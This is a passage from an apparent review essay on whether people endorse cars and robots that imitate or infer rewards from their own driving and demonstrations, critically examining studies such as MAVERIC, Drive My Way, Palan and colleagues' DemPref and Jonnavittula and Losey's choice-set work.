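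Hartwich and colleagues then tested 20 younger drivers, 18 of them from the simulator study, in a real car on a closed track. The car accelerated to 30 km/h and braked to a stop using each person's own speed profile, a fast profile and a slow one. Overall comfort didn't differ significantly between the three. People found the braking in the fast profile slightly more pleasant than in their own, and disliked the slow profile, partly because it started braking too early. Their own profile always came first, so these ratings could reflect the order as well as the driving.

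### Rides that only resemble the driver's own

Three other studies are relevant, although none replayed anyone's driving. In *The exploration of autonomous vehicle driving styles* (2016), Yusof, Karjanto and colleagues took assertive and defensive drivers on real roads in a car that simulated automated driving. Participants preferred the defensive style overall, and the results suggested that assertive drivers may not want a car that drives the way they do.

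*Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics* (Vasile, Seitz and colleagues, 2023) seems at first to contradict this. Researchers from Mercedes-Benz and the University of Duisburg-Essen had 42 Mercedes employees drive a German motorway and later ride along it in the passenger seat. The researchers presented the car as automated, though a safety driver supervised its assistance systems and sometimes stepped in. On their scale from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), the car scored about 0.18 and the participants averaged 0.38. The 23 participants who drove much like the car rated its comfort at 2.26 on a scale from −3 to 3, while the 19 more aggressive drivers rated it at 1.83. The researchers found no relation between perceived safety and the difference in style.

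This compares different people in the same car. The aggressive drivers never rode in a car that drove the way they do, so the result can't show that they would have preferred their own driving. They may have disliked a car that kept strictly to speed limits and never exceeded 130 km/h, but they might have disliked being driven at their usual speed and following distance even more. The relation between style difference and comfort was also very weak (a rank correlation of 0.09), and its statistical significance is based on more than 2,500 ratings from 42 people, so it has the same problem of repeated answers as Basu and colleagues' study.

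In *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Shah, Weber and Luedtke, 2026), fourteen people drove a highway in a moving simulator, then adjusted an automated car's behavior on a touchscreen while riding in it, so they weren't limited to a few fixed rides. The rides they settled on were slower and smoother than their own driving, kept closer to the middle of the lane and left larger gaps. The speed and gaps are good evidence of a preference, but the smoothness and lane position are weaker evidence because an automated controller is likely to be steadier than a person whatever settings she picks.

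Shah and colleagues go further and call the preferences "often inversely related" to manual driving, because a measure of similarity between each person's two driving profiles was mostly negative. I don't think this follows. If they standardized manual and automated drives together, and everyone chose an automated ride more cautious than their own driving, the two sets of profiles would fall on opposite sides of the average. The measure would then be negative even if the fastest drivers had chosen the fastest automated rides.

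### Age, driving style and the simulator

Age explains little of the disagreement. Basu's students wanted a more defensive car, and so did Haselberger's participants, who were 29 on average. But Hartwich's younger group, who were 28 on average, leaned towards their own style. Vasile and colleagues review one study in which younger drivers rejected their own style most strongly, and another in which older drivers preferred theirs to a more aggressive alternative. The older drivers in Chemnitz wanted a faster ride, but perhaps only because they drove slowly themselves.

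The type of simulator doesn't explain the differing results either. In stationary simulators, Basu's participants preferred more defensive driving, while Hartwich's older participants preferred faster driving. In moving simulators, Haselberger's participants preferred a calmer style, while those at DLR had a mostly favorable view of their own style. Yusof's participants preferred a defensive car on real roads, while Hartwich's disliked the slow profile on the test track.

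Differences in people's own driving style explain the results better. Suppose most passengers want roughly the same ride, fairly brisk but smooth and with generous gaps. Defensive drivers would then be content with something close to their own driving, aggressive drivers would want a calmer car, and very slow drivers would want a faster one. That fits the DLR drivers who left short gaps, Yusof's assertive drivers and Hartwich's older group. In interviews, Hartwich's participants consistently said they wanted driving that was brisk but not jerky and that anticipated what was ahead. A single scale from aggressive to defensive can't represent this well, because a passenger may want both higher speed and gentler braking.

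But some of this apparent agreement could be an artifact. Someone who drove unusually fast on the day of recording probably drives more slowly on average, so if she prefers her usual style, she will appear to want a calmer one. Also, if the most aggressive driver in a study prefers any ride other than her own, it has to be a calmer one, because no one else in the study drives as aggressively. Repeated recordings, such as the 25 per situation at DLR, reduce the first problem but not the second.

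### Driving, riding and misjudging oneself

The gap between own and preferred style has at least three possible explanations, and they can all be true of the same person.

One possible explanation is that passengers lack control. A driver who follows closely knows when she will brake, but as a passenger she has to trust the car to do it. Basu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Horswill and McKenna in which people preferred lower speeds when they weren't in control. In Haselberger's study, people felt less relaxed during their own replay when a truck approached, even though the car was repeating their own steering. In the passive car, which moved aside for trucks, they stayed about as relaxed as before.

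Hartwich's hand-control recordings also support this explanation. Riding in their own style nearly removed younger drivers' discomfort at a red light and a highway exit, but not at an intersection with waiting cross traffic or when joining the highway. In interviews, participants said they didn't know whether the car had detected the other vehicles. Changing the driving style wouldn't fully resolve that uncertainty, since the car was already driving in their own style.

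A small change in how much close approaches bother the commuter would reverse her choice. When she drove, each close approach lowered a trip's score by 0.5, and her usual trip scored 2.8 to the calm one's 2.4. If each close approach lowers the score by 1.0 when she is a passenger, her usual trip scores only 0.8 and the calm one still scores 2.4. The two trips tie at a penalty of 0.6, so she would prefer the calm trip if close approaches bothered her just over 20 percent more as a passenger than as a driver.

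Another explanation is that people do want a car that drives like them but misjudge how they drive. Basu and colleagues favor this explanation, and the direction of the errors fits it. In tasks 2 and 3, several participants believed they drove more defensively than they did, and participants on average preferred a more defensive style than their own. In task 1, several believed they drove more aggressively than they did, and the average preference also shifted toward a more aggressive style.

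But the correlation of .86 could also arise because people who enjoy a ride conclude that it resembles their own driving, since they think of themselves as good drivers. Participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the study can't show which judgment came first. People also seem to judge their driving more accurately when they describe it than when they try to recognize it. Vasile's participants rated their driving on a scale from calm to sporty, and their answers agreed fairly well with measurements of how they drove (a rank correlation of 0.49). Someone may know that she drives faster than most people and still fail to recognize a recording of her own driving from the passenger's point of view. The same participants said a passenger would call their driving sportier than they would themselves, which suggests that some of the misjudgment comes from moving to the passenger's seat.

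The remaining explanation is that driving reflects habit and skill as well as preference. Hartwich and colleagues think older people drive slowly and brake early partly to compensate for slower reactions, and see no reason for them to want this from a car that doesn't have their limitations. In Haselberger's study, participants rated the computer that simply held the center of the lane as more reliable than their own steering, perhaps because it made no small corrections.

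Habit may persist even when people try to set it aside. On the return leg of the motorway drive, Vasile and colleagues asked participants to demonstrate how they would want an automated car to drive. Their average score went from 0.38 to 0.36, which was not a significant change. After riding in the much more defensive car, 26 of the 42 named its style as their favorite or as one of several they would choose. Some of them may have wanted that style all along but been unable to produce it when driving, or they may have discovered only as passengers that they liked it.

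If the commuter dislikes only the random wobbles and late corrections in her own driving, a car that optimizes an inferred reward could improve on a replay, because the optimizer would probably leave them out. But the car would keep her habits, and recordings of her driving contain no evidence of preferences she has only as a passenger.

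## Driving generated by a model of the individual driver

A car needs a model of how the commuter drives, not just a replay of her past drives, to take her along a road she has never driven. Engineers have built such models both with and without a reward.

*Learning driving styles for autonomous vehicles from demonstration*, by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard (2015), is an early example that uses a reward. They used IRL to fit a cost function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, to a person's driving, so that the car could plan its own trips to keep that cost low. The study covers three steps of the sequence (own demonstrations, an inferred reward and optimized behavior) but lacks the driver's rating. Schwager and colleagues criticize it, among other studies, for checking only how well a model copies the driver.

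*Learning Side-by-Side Navigation for Personal Mobility Vehicles from Human Drivers* (October 2026) is an example of a check on copying. It uses IRL to fit one set of weights to the pooled choices of people recorded driving small vehicles in pairs. For each recorded instant, the planner generates possible paths for the next three seconds, and the path closest to what the driver did counts as the driver's choice. To test the weights, the researchers left out one pair of drivers at a time, refitted the weights, and checked how highly the new weights ranked that pair's choices among the candidates. The average was 0.898 on a scale where 1 is the top rank and 0.5 is chance.

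The model predicts drivers' choices well. The fitted weights made a typical choice about 4.2 times as likely as random guessing would. But giving every feature the same weight made it about 2.7 times as likely, so much of the resemblance came from the features the engineers chose before inferring any preferences. These figures also don't measure how the drivers would feel about riding in the vehicle.

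### Three numbers for a driving style

In *MAVERIC*, Schrum, Sumner and colleagues (2023) asked drivers to rate cars whose driving was modeled on their own, but the system does not infer a reward. Instead, a neural network learns an embedding, a short list of numbers that represents each driver, from that person's driving. Three numbers were enough, since longer lists did not predict driving significantly better.

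Separate parts of the network turn the embedding into targets for the car. One part combines the embedding with the speed of the car ahead to set a following distance. Another predicts when to change lanes, using the embedding, the recent speeds of both cars and the gap between them. A third sets the speed. Conventional controllers then hold the target speed until the car gets close to the one ahead, when they switch to holding the following distance. They also steer lane changes along a smooth curve. The system never scores possible trips to pick the best one, so it has no reward that could be right or wrong. MAVERIC is imitation in the narrow sense, except that it copies a driver's speeds, gaps and lane changes instead of her pedal and wheel movements.

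The network also learns to predict a driver's score on a questionnaire about aggressive driving, which runs from 11 to 55 points, from the same three numbers. Self-reported aggression therefore increases along one direction in the embedding space. Moving the commuter's embedding 15 points up in that direction produces a bolder version of her driving, and moving it 15 points down produces a more cautious one. Moving it at right angles to that direction keeps her aggression the same but changes other habits, such as how close she gets to a slower car before braking or changing lanes.

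This removes a problem with the replay studies, where the most aggressive drivers had no bolder ride to try. In MAVERIC, everyone can ride in both a bolder and a calmer version of their own driving, except people near either end of the questionnaire's scale, because the shift stops at 11 and 55. The controllers also smooth out a driver's wobbles, so wobbles are less likely to cause a low rating than they were in a replay.

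Thirty people supplied the training data. Each drove for ten minutes in a moving-platform simulator, on a two-lane highway in light traffic. Four of them were professional drivers who demonstrated aggressive and cautious styles as well as their own. Schrum and colleagues then froze the network and recruited 24 new people, half of them from the general public. Each new participant drove first, so the system could find an embedding for them, and then rode in four cars: one that mimicked the participant, a bolder version, a more cautious version and one with the right-angle shift.

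The mimicking car matched people's speed with 93.6 percent accuracy and their number of lane changes with 81 percent. Accuracy was 92.4 percent for the distance to the car behind when merging back, and 80 to 82 percent for two measures of time gaps.

The speed figure is less impressive than it looks. Average speeds ranged from 54.5 mph at the cautious end of the embedding space to 78.6 mph at the aggressive end. If drivers were spread evenly over that range, a car that drove everyone at 66.5 mph would be off by only about 9 percent on average. Schrum and colleagues found that the mimicking car was significantly closer to the participant's own driving than the bolder and cautious cars on every driving measure they compared, but they had designed those two cars to differ from the participant. A car that mimicked somebody else would have been a harder test.

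### Who preferred a different style

After each ride, participants rated the car's intelligence and competence, their own discomfort and their trust in the car. More than 20 percent preferred the bolder version to the mimicking car, and more than 25 percent preferred the cautious version.

The remaining half or so did not necessarily want their own style, because the percentages seem to come from comparing ratings of separate rides rather than from asking people to choose. Someone could rate both alternatives above the mimicking car, or rate all the cars the same. The split also depends on the question. Fifteen of the 24 rated the cautious car at least as competent as the mimicking one, and nine found the bolder car more comfortable. No scale directly measured whether participants would want to ride this way every day, a question Basu and colleagues did ask, so trust and discomfort are the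 closest measures of endorsement.

Schrum and colleagues then looked for traits that might explain participants' preferences. They call this analysis exploratory and make no causal claims. The clearest result was that more conscientious participants tended to give the mimicking car lower scores relative to the cautious one on competence (a correlation of −.71), trust (−.62) and intelligence (−.50).

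That seems to mean that conscientious people want a more cautious car, but another set of correlations complicates this. According to the labels on these correlations, conscientious people also rated the mimicking car lower relative to the *bolder* one (−.51 for competence), although Schrum and colleagues describe them as comparing the cautious car with the bolder one. If the labels are right, conscientious people may simply have judged a car that copied their own driving more harshly.

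Some of the correlations with personality could also be due to chance. Five traits, two comparisons between cars and four ratings make 40 possible correlations, and about two of those would reach significance by luck. Schrum and colleagues report nine significant correlations. Eight are for conscientiousness, which probably does matter in some way, but these aren't independent findings, because people who trust a car also tend to call it competent. The ninth, which could easily be luck, is that people more open to experience were relatively more comfortable in the bolder car (.49).

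Participants also rated a car as more intelligent (correlation of .34) and more competent (.27) the more they thought it drove like them. The reported correlation with trust is only .16, with a p-value of .001, but a correlation that small across 96 ratings should have a p-value of about .12, so one of these numbers is probably a misprint. The 96 ratings also came from just 24 people. And as in Basu and colleagues' study, people may have decided that a car drove like them because they liked it.

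The faster people said they drove, the smaller the mimicking car's advantage over the bolder car in ratings of intelligence (a correlation of −.58), competence (−.44) and trust (−.43). This conflicts with the replay studies and with Yusof and colleagues' road test, in which assertive drivers preferred a defensive car. One explanation is that earlier participants never rode in a car that drove like a bolder version of them. Another is that the aggression scale limited how much bolder the car could be. If fast drivers were already near the top of the scale, their "bolder" car was hardly bolder, and they would have rated the two cars much the same. The correlation could then come entirely from other participants disliking the bolder car, even if no fast driver wanted more aggression.

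### When the reward is resemblance

More recent systems often do use a reward, but engineers define it as similarity to the driver. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Drive My Way* that earlier methods, including IRL, need large and varied datasets and scale poorly as the number of users grows. They start from an existing model that drives from camera images and written instructions, then adjust it to each person with reinforcement learning. The reward is how closely the car's action matches what the driver did in the same situation. Maximizing this reward means copying the driver, without inferring what she wants.

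Thirty people drove 20 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator and filled in a questionnaire about their background and driving history. Wang and colleagues trained one network to summarize the questionnaire and another to summarize the driving, so that the two summaries of the same person would be similar. After training, they could adapt the car to a driver using only the questionnaire, so they adapted it to 25 of the drivers and also tested it on the other five.

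Wang and colleagues evaluated the personal styles in two ways. First, they sorted the drivers into groups by their recordings and counted how often software placed the car's driving in the right driver's group. It did so on 11 of 12 test routes for each of two drivers from the training data, and on 10 of 12 for two new drivers. Second, ten evaluators compared drivers' recordings with the car's driving and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. The ratings averaged 8.7 and 8.3 for the two training drivers, and 7.8 and 8.0 for the two new ones. Across the ten drivers for whom the paper reports both measures, the two correlate at about .96, so they probably capture much the same thing.

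Wang and colleagues describe the result as alignment with individual preferences, but they don't say whether any of the ten evaluators were among the drivers. The evaluators also rated likeness, not how much they would enjoy the ride. In a separate test, five evaluators did judge comfort and perceived safety, but the car was following instructions to drive aggressively, neutrally or conservatively. These evaluators also judged from short video clips, which make it hard to tell how a hard stop would feel.

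A model's imitation of a driver can be recognizable without being accurate. The training is designed to separate the driving of people with dissimilar profiles, which should make each person's driving easier to identify. An exaggerated version of the commuter's driving might be the easiest to identify, but she might like it less than a less distinctive one.

One of the comparison systems in this test comes closer to having a personal reward. In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving*, Surmann, de Heuvel and Bennewitz (2025) trained a car to drive under any mix of weights that the user sets on speed, comfort, efficiency and aggressiveness. Wang and colleagues instead calculated the weights from each driver's recorded driving, a crude way of inferring a reward. Evaluators rated the resulting driving's similarity to the four drivers at only 3.5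 to 6.2.

The reward features may be part of the problem. In Surmann and colleagues' design, the speed reward is highest at a target based on the speed limit, and a fixed part of the reward penalizes speeding, so no choice of weights can directly express a preference for driving 10 mph over the limit. The car therefore drives differently from someone who speeds, though that person might still prefer its driving when she is a passenger.

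### A car that people preferred

*Driving Like Yourself* has a "style reward model" that also measures resemblance. It turns a drive into ten numbers describing its style, and fine-tuning moves the car's numbers towards the driver's. To measure how much one person's driving varies, the researchers recorded 50 drivers on four routes of about a kilometer each. Each person drove two of the routes eight times and the other two twice. On the researchers' similarity score, drives by the same person averaged 0.941 and drives by different people averaged 0.681.

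In the main results, fine-tuning on a person's own trips raised the car's similarity to that person from 0.665 to 0.680. If these scores are comparable with those two figures, each car ended up resembling its driver about as much as a stranger does. The method reached 0.706 in the separate comparison with IRL and direct copying, but that is still much closer to the score for strangers than to the score for the same person.

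Yet in the preference test, participants chose the personalized cars over the original model about three quarters of the time. The test had 50 participants, the same as the number of recorded drivers, but the researchers don't say whether people were judging models of themselves or what question they answered. They interpret the preference as a sign that their similarity score agrees with how people perceive driving style.

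A simpler explanation is that the personalized cars drove better. Fine-tuning also raised a general score for driving performance from 58.2 to 70.1, although the share of routes completed successfully fell slightly, from 98.9 to 98.4 percent. Participants could have preferred the improved car no matter whose driving it was modeled on. To rule this out, each participant would need to compare a car fine-tuned on her own driving with one fine-tuned on someone else's, without knowing which was which. General improvements would then benefit both cars.

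### Resemblance and endorsement in model evaluation

The studies use four kinds of evidence, and a car could score high on any of them without having learned what the driver wants.

| Evidence | Example | What else could explain a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to recorded driving | Speed accuracy in Schrum and colleagues' study; the ten evaluators' ratings in Wang and colleagues' | Most people drive alike on the measure used |
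| Recognition of the driver's style | Sorting by software in Wang and colleagues' study | The car exaggerates the driver's habits |
| General appeal | Preference over the original model in *Driving Like Yourself* | The car drives better for everyone |
| Endorsement by the demonstrator | Trust and comfort ratings in Schrum and colleagues' study | A car modeled on someone else would have pleased her as much |

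A car with a higher resemblance score can be worse for the person it imitates. Suppose again that the commuter minds close approaches twice as much when she is a passenger, so that her usual trip scores 0.8 and the calm one 2.4. A car halfway between them saves 4.5 minutes, has 2 close approaches and scores 1.6. The exact copy resembles her driving most, followed by the halfway car and then the calm car, but she would rank them in the opposite order as a passenger. An engineer who kept adjusting the car to drive more like her would make it worse for her with each change.

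Resemblance scores also tend to treat errors in opposite directions alike. A car that drives 5 mph faster than the driver herself and one that drives 5 mph slower would usually get the same score, but she may barely notice the difference in one and refuse to ride in the other.

Resemblance is still worth measuring alongside endorsement. If the commuter dislikes a car meant to drive like her, a researcher needs to know whether it does before concluding that she doesn't want her own style. Schrum and colleagues could check this because they measured the driving and collected ratings from the same people.

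Some evaluations measure resemblance on a scale that comes from the model itself. Liu and colleagues trained their system, STAGE, to rate how aggressive any driving is. They call the method preference learning, but to save labor they used rules to decide which of two actions was more aggressive, based on speed, throttle, distance to other cars and position in the lane. They then used this scale to compare STAGE's driving with a person's. High agreement shows that STAGE can reproduce a level of aggressiveness as measured on its own scale. Riders can also move a slider until the car's driving suits them. The settings they chose would be some evidence of what they endorse, but the evaluation doesn't include them.

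### The missing experiment

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 in which drivers rated a car that optimized a reward inferred from their own driving. The closest studies either did not infer a reward or used a simulated passenger. Shah and colleagues' participants, for example, rode in the car and set its style themselves, so their preferences did not have to be inferred from their driving.

In *Exploiting Prior Knowledge in Preferential Learning of Individualized Autonomous Vehicle Driving Styles* (2025), a car learns from choices between pairs of driving styles, but in the simulation experiment a computer model of a driver makes the choices. The researchers built their driver models from 22 laps of a 2.4-kilometer test track, during which advanced drivers followed instructions to drive either comfortably or quickly. A simulated passenger built this way presumably prefers rides that resemble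 the recorded laps. The experiment can measure how quickly the method finds such a ride, but it rests on the assumption that people want to be driven the way they drive.

In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (2026), the researchers wrote the simulated passengers' emotions themselves instead of deriving them from anyone's driving. One passenger, Alice, has emotions that depend only on speed, and the controller learned to put between 87 and 98 percent of its weight on speed. Another passenger, Bob, has emotions that depend on both speed and acceleration. The researchers warn against treating the weights learned for Bob as estimates of his own, because the controller penalizes squared acceleration and a squared shortfall in speed, while Bob's emotions depend directly on speed and acceleration. The controller also has a separate penalty for motion sickness, which acceleration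 affects too.

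## Robots rated by the people who taught them

Palan and colleagues used a robot arm to run the experiment that is missing for cars. Each of the 15 participants taught the arm twice, with a different method each time, and rated the optimized behavior both times, so two rewards inferred for the same person can be compared.

### Two ways of teaching one arm

For one method, participants steered the arm through five demonstrations, and the researchers inferred a reward with Bayesian IRL, the probabilistic updating described earlier. For the other, which Palan and colleagues call DemPref, participants gave one demonstration and then made 15 choices, each between two movements that the software had generated. The researchers chose these amounts because the two methods came about equally close to the true reward when tested with a simulated person. They also varied which method came first, so that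 practice with the keyboard wouldn't favor either.

The reward depended on three features: the gripper's average distance from the goal, from the table and from a box in the way. Participants judged each arm's behavior and rated how easy the arm was to train. They then said which robot had done the task better and which system they would rather use for a similar task.

People preferred DemPref to IRL in both of these direct comparisons (p = .0201 for each). If every answer was a choice between the two, that p-value corresponds to a 12 to 3 split. An exact test of that split gives about .035, which would have risen to about .12 if one more person had chosen IRL. The preference is probably real, but the evidence comes from very few people.

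Participants did not find DemPref significantly easier to use (p = .297), even though it required far less steering. The long wait for each choice may have cancelled out the benefit, and one participant found it "tricky" to work out what the choices were about. With 15 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

The comparisons also don't show how much people liked the winning condition. The IRL condition often failed completely, so the winner didn't have to be good to beat it. The question about which system people would rather use covers the teaching as well as the behavior, so someone could have answered it based only on the keyboard.

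### Why the arm stayed away from the goal

The IRL arm failed by putting too much weight on avoiding the box, as the robot with reward B did in the earlier example. Palan and colleagues call this overfitting to the training layout and expect that better features and more varied layouts would fix it.

Their formula for updating the weights may have contributed. It leaves out the sum over alternative movements, so the most likely weights are proportional to the feature totals of the demonstrations. For example, if the only two features are closeness to the goal and distance from the box, and a demonstration scores 0.6 and 0.8 on them, the most likely weights are also 0.6 and 0.8. This is true whether the person steered wide of the box on purpose or the box was far from every sensible path. If Palan and colleagues also used this formula for the IRL arm, as seems likely, the inferred reward could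 have reflected where the box was rather than what the person preferred. A choice between two movements in the same layout avoids this problem, because whatever the two have in common cancels out.

Their simulated version of the arm task fits this explanation. Learning was slower when it started from three demonstrations than from one. Palan and colleagues blame the quality of the demonstrations, since good ones are harder to produce with an arm than in their other two tasks. But an optimizer that knew the true reward produced these demonstrations without a keyboard, so clumsy steering can't explain the result. Clumsy steering probably did make things worse for the human participants, who had to give five demonstrations in the IRL condition.

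### People who can't demonstrate what they want

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, put the sum over alternatives back and changed what goes into it. They consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee upright but can't avoid tilting the cup. The movements she is able to demonstrate are her choice set, $C$, and the model of noisy rationality becomes

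$$P(\xi \mid w, C) = \frac{\exp(\beta R(\xi))}{\sum_{\xi' \in C} \exp(\beta R(\xi'))}$$

IRL usually assumes that $C$ contains every movement the robot can make. For example, suppose the robot initially considers two rewards equally likely, the share of coffee that stays in the cup and the share that spills. The demonstrator can do no better than spill 75 percent, so she demonstrates that. With β = 4, the robot's conclusion depends on what it assumes she could have done instead.

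| Spills the robot assumes she could have demonstrated | Chance she wants the coffee kept in, after one demonstration | After three identical demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent | 12% | 0.2% |
| 75 or 100 percent | 73% | 95% |
| 75 percent only | 50% | 50% |

If we assume she could have kept all the coffee in the cup, spilling most of it looks deliberate, and each further demonstration makes that wrong conclusion more certain. If we assume her only alternative was to spill everything, the same demonstration is evidence that she was trying not to spill. Leaving out the sum gives the same answers as the first row, because the sum is equal for both rewards when the full range of spills is available.

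Jonnavittula and Losey prove a general version of this for a person who always picks the best movement available to her. If the robot overestimates the set of movements she can choose from, it becomes too confident and in the worst case is certain of the wrong reward, while if it underestimates the set, it stays too uncertain and in the worst case learns nothing. They argue that robots should err toward underestimating the set.

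The robot still has to estimate the choice set, and it can't rely on her to show it her worse options, because she is trying to give good demonstrations. Someone with β = 5 who can only tilt the cup or overturn it has at most a 29 percent chance of overturning it even once in 50 demonstrations. Jonnavittula and Losey's software therefore generates alternatives by altering each demonstration. It adds small random errors, and it looks for similar movements that need fewer joystick commands and for others that need fewer changes of command. She should have been able to make all of these movements, so whatever her demonstration did better is a clue to what she wanted.

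The researchers tested this by having ten students teach a seven-jointed robot arm three tasks that had been made impossible to demonstrate properly. Dropping trash into a bin behind an obstacle required rotating the arm, but the joystick controlled only the hand's position. When students tried to stack a marker, the software added noise to the arm's motion. In the coffee task, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. Students gave three to five demonstrations of each task, and the researchers used three methods to infer a reward from them. One method assumed that every movement was possible, another compared the demonstrations only with randomly disturbed versions of them, and the third used all three kinds of alternative.

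The third method estimated the weights most accurately and had the lowest regret, which is the difference in true reward between the best possible movement and the one the robot chose. In a survey, participants rated its behavior significantly higher than that of the other two (p < .01), and one called it "the only one I would trust." The survey asked them whether the robot had learned their objective, behaved intuitively and gone beyond their demonstrations, and whether they trusted it and would use the method again.

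Participants approved of behavior they could not have demonstrated themselves, so their approval can't come from recognizing their own movements. In that respect, it is better evidence about an inferred reward than a favorable rating of a robot that copied their demonstrations well. The same people rejected the robot that reproduced their demonstrations, so resemblance to the demonstrations would have been a poor measure of success.

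But the handicaps always pushed people away from the goal, as the method assumes. The method could go wrong with someone who is already doing exactly what she wants. Suppose the commuter keeps a two-second gap because she likes it, and the software compares her driving only with careless versions with shorter gaps. It may infer that longer gaps are always better and leave four seconds. Jonnavittula and Losey also acknowledge that their alternatives depend on settings that may need tuning for each environment.

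### When the experimenters choose the goal

Jonnavittula and Losey also assigned the goal, so in both studies the ratings partly measure task success. Whatever their tastes, everyone could see that an arm had failed if it never approached the goal or spilled the coffee. Palan and colleagues' instructions left some room for personal preference, since people could differ over how much clearance the box needed or how low the arm should stay. The researchers could have tested whether people did differ by asking each participant to rate an arm that someone else had taught. If people rated it as highly as their own, the reward would have captured the instructions but no personal preferences.

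A later study, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), let participants set more of the goal themselves. They first ranked the features of a task, described in plain language, so that their choices would be consistent. They then answered 30 questions about which of two movements they preferred. Half the questions came from an older method that tries to rule out as many weights as possible, and half from a new one that also considers whether a person can tell the two movements apart. In a driving simulation and a tossing task, 15 people compared the behaviors optimized under the two resulting rewards and significantly preferred the behavior from the new method (p < .05). These participants judged optimized behavior against their own priorities, but they never gave demonstrations, so the result can't show whether demonstrations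 lead to behavior that people endorse.

An advantage of assigned goals is that researchers know what the robot should have learned, so they can check whether people's approval tracks its accuracy. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) had 12 people teach a simulated arm three features, such as how close it was to a laptop. They dragged the arm from places where the feature was strong to places where it was weak, and the software learned a function from these traces. Participants rated their teaching before and after seeing a picture of what the robot had learned.

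People whose teaching was more accurate than average on all three features were more confident that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw the result (p = .001). They were also more likely to think they had succeeded, and they found teaching easier, but those differences (both p = .02) would probably not remain significant after correcting for the number of questions. So people who are told what to teach seem to have some idea of whether it worked. Bobu and colleagues note that they still need to test features that people know only implicitly, which matter most when someone brings her own goal.

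Researchers still assign goals for practical reasons. In *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), 12 people typed corrections until a robot's behavior matched a preference the researchers had fixed in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics, which kept conditions the same for everyone. *CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which movements to show people, inferred rewards from participants' choices and compared them with a known true reward. Both designs measure accuracy well, but participants' approval would mean that the robot had met the researchers' goal.

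### Robots taught by someone else

Household chores depend more on personal taste. In two studies, participants rated both what a robot had learned from them and what it had learned from other people, with very different results.

In Jain and colleagues (2016), *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback*, people improved movements that the robot proposed, without giving full demonstrations. A person could pick a better movement from a list or adjust part of the proposed one, on the arm itself or in a simulator. The software then changed its weights by the difference in features between the improved movement and its own:

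$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \Phi(\text{improved}) - \Phi(\text{proposed})$$

This produces a scoring function, which is the inferred reward. The person only has to show a better movement, not the best one, so the method suits people who can't demonstrate well. Five students taught a Baxter robot to handle groceries at a checkout, and two taught a PR2 robot household tasks. The researchers chose the ten tasks, but each student decided how the robot should move and gave feedback until satisfied with its top-ranked movement. On Baxter, this took an average of 5.5 minutes per task.

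The students then rated their own results and one another's from 1 to 5.

| Student and robot | Movements the student taught | Movements other students taught |
|---|---|---|
| Baxter 1 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| Baxter 2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Baxter 3 | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Baxter 4 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Baxter 5 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| PR2 1 | 3.5 | 3.6 |
| PR2 2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Jain and colleagues report an average difference of 0.6 between the two scores on Baxter and conclude that preferences varied only marginally. That figure ignores which score was higher. On average, students rated their own results only 0.24 higher than other people's, and as many of the seven preferred other people's results as preferred their own. They seem to have gained little from teaching the robot themselves.

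The tasks may explain this, since most people want a robot to carry eggs low over the table, keep a knife away from bystanders and not move water over a laptop. When nearly everyone agrees, a reward inferred from one person will also suit others, so a high rating is not evidence that the robot has learned anything about the individual. The student who gave a score of 3.0 had taught the robot until satisfied and still rated the results in the middle of the scale, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction as endorsement.

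Kapelyukh and Johns (2021), in *My House, My Rules*, found a large difference between a person's own arrangements and a stranger's. Their neural network turns someone's arrangements of objects into a short list of numbers, much as MAVERIC does with driving, and uses the list to predict where that person would put things, without inferring a reward. They trained it on arrangements by 67 people in a tidying simulator, then had eight new people arrange scenes and score the system's arrangements from 0 to 10 for tidiness, according to their own preferences.

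After seeing how a person arranged one scene, the system arranged another for them, and its arrangements received an average rating of 9.65. Copies of a random other person's arrangement of the same scene averaged only 5.88. This comparison, which Palan and colleagues' study lacked, strongly suggests that the system had learned something specific to each person.

The preference in this test was easy to learn, though. People had to sort abstract shapes into two lines, by shape or by color, and one example is enough to tell which rule someone uses, while a preference for where the glasses go might take many. An arrangement that followed the other rule would look wrong to the rater however neat it was. If half of the strangers had used the rater's rule and scored 9, the other half would have averaged less than 3.

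For a dining table and an office desk, the researchers compared personalized arrangements with a generic tidy one based on everyone's examples. The personalized arrangements scored higher for both the table (9.12 vs. 6.98) and the desk (8.90 vs. 7.82), and all eight people ranked the personalized method higher. The advantage was smaller than with the abstract shapes, but the generic arrangement was a stronger baseline than a random stranger's.

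Some people preferred the system's version of a scene to their own example. At the dining table, the system's versions had an average rating of 9.12, compared with 8.60 for people's own examples. At the desk, people's own examples rated higher, at 9.18 to 8.90. Kapelyukh and Johns think the network uses what it has learned about other people to correct small slips in placement. So a person can endorse a system's behavior more than her own demonstration even when the system has no reward to optimize.

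### How reliable is a person's rating of her own arrangement?

In *DegustaBot*, Newman, Gupta and colleagues (2024) had 199 people set virtual tables with their choice of plates, cups and cutlery. After setting each table, participants rated their agreement with "This is my preferred table arrangement" from 0 to 100. They then rated a copy in which the software had randomly moved and rotated items. The researchers counted the copy as acceptable if its rating was less than 0.2 (presumably 20 points) below the original's.

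Even when the copy was nearly identical to the original, only 72.7 percent of ratings met this standard. So a robot that reproduced people's arrangements almost perfectly would seem to fail more than a quarter of the time. Some people may care about tiny displacements, but others probably moved the slider carelessly. Either way, a study that collects one rating from each person will reject some correct rewards.

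Newman and colleagues' own system gives a general-purpose vision and language model pictures of someone's previous tables and prompts it to set a new one. The system doesn't infer a reward, and participants didn't rate its tables. Instead, the researchers measured how much each table differed from the one the person had made, and used the ratings of displaced copies to estimate how many people would accept it. They concluded that at least 20 percent of people would accept about half of the system's tables.

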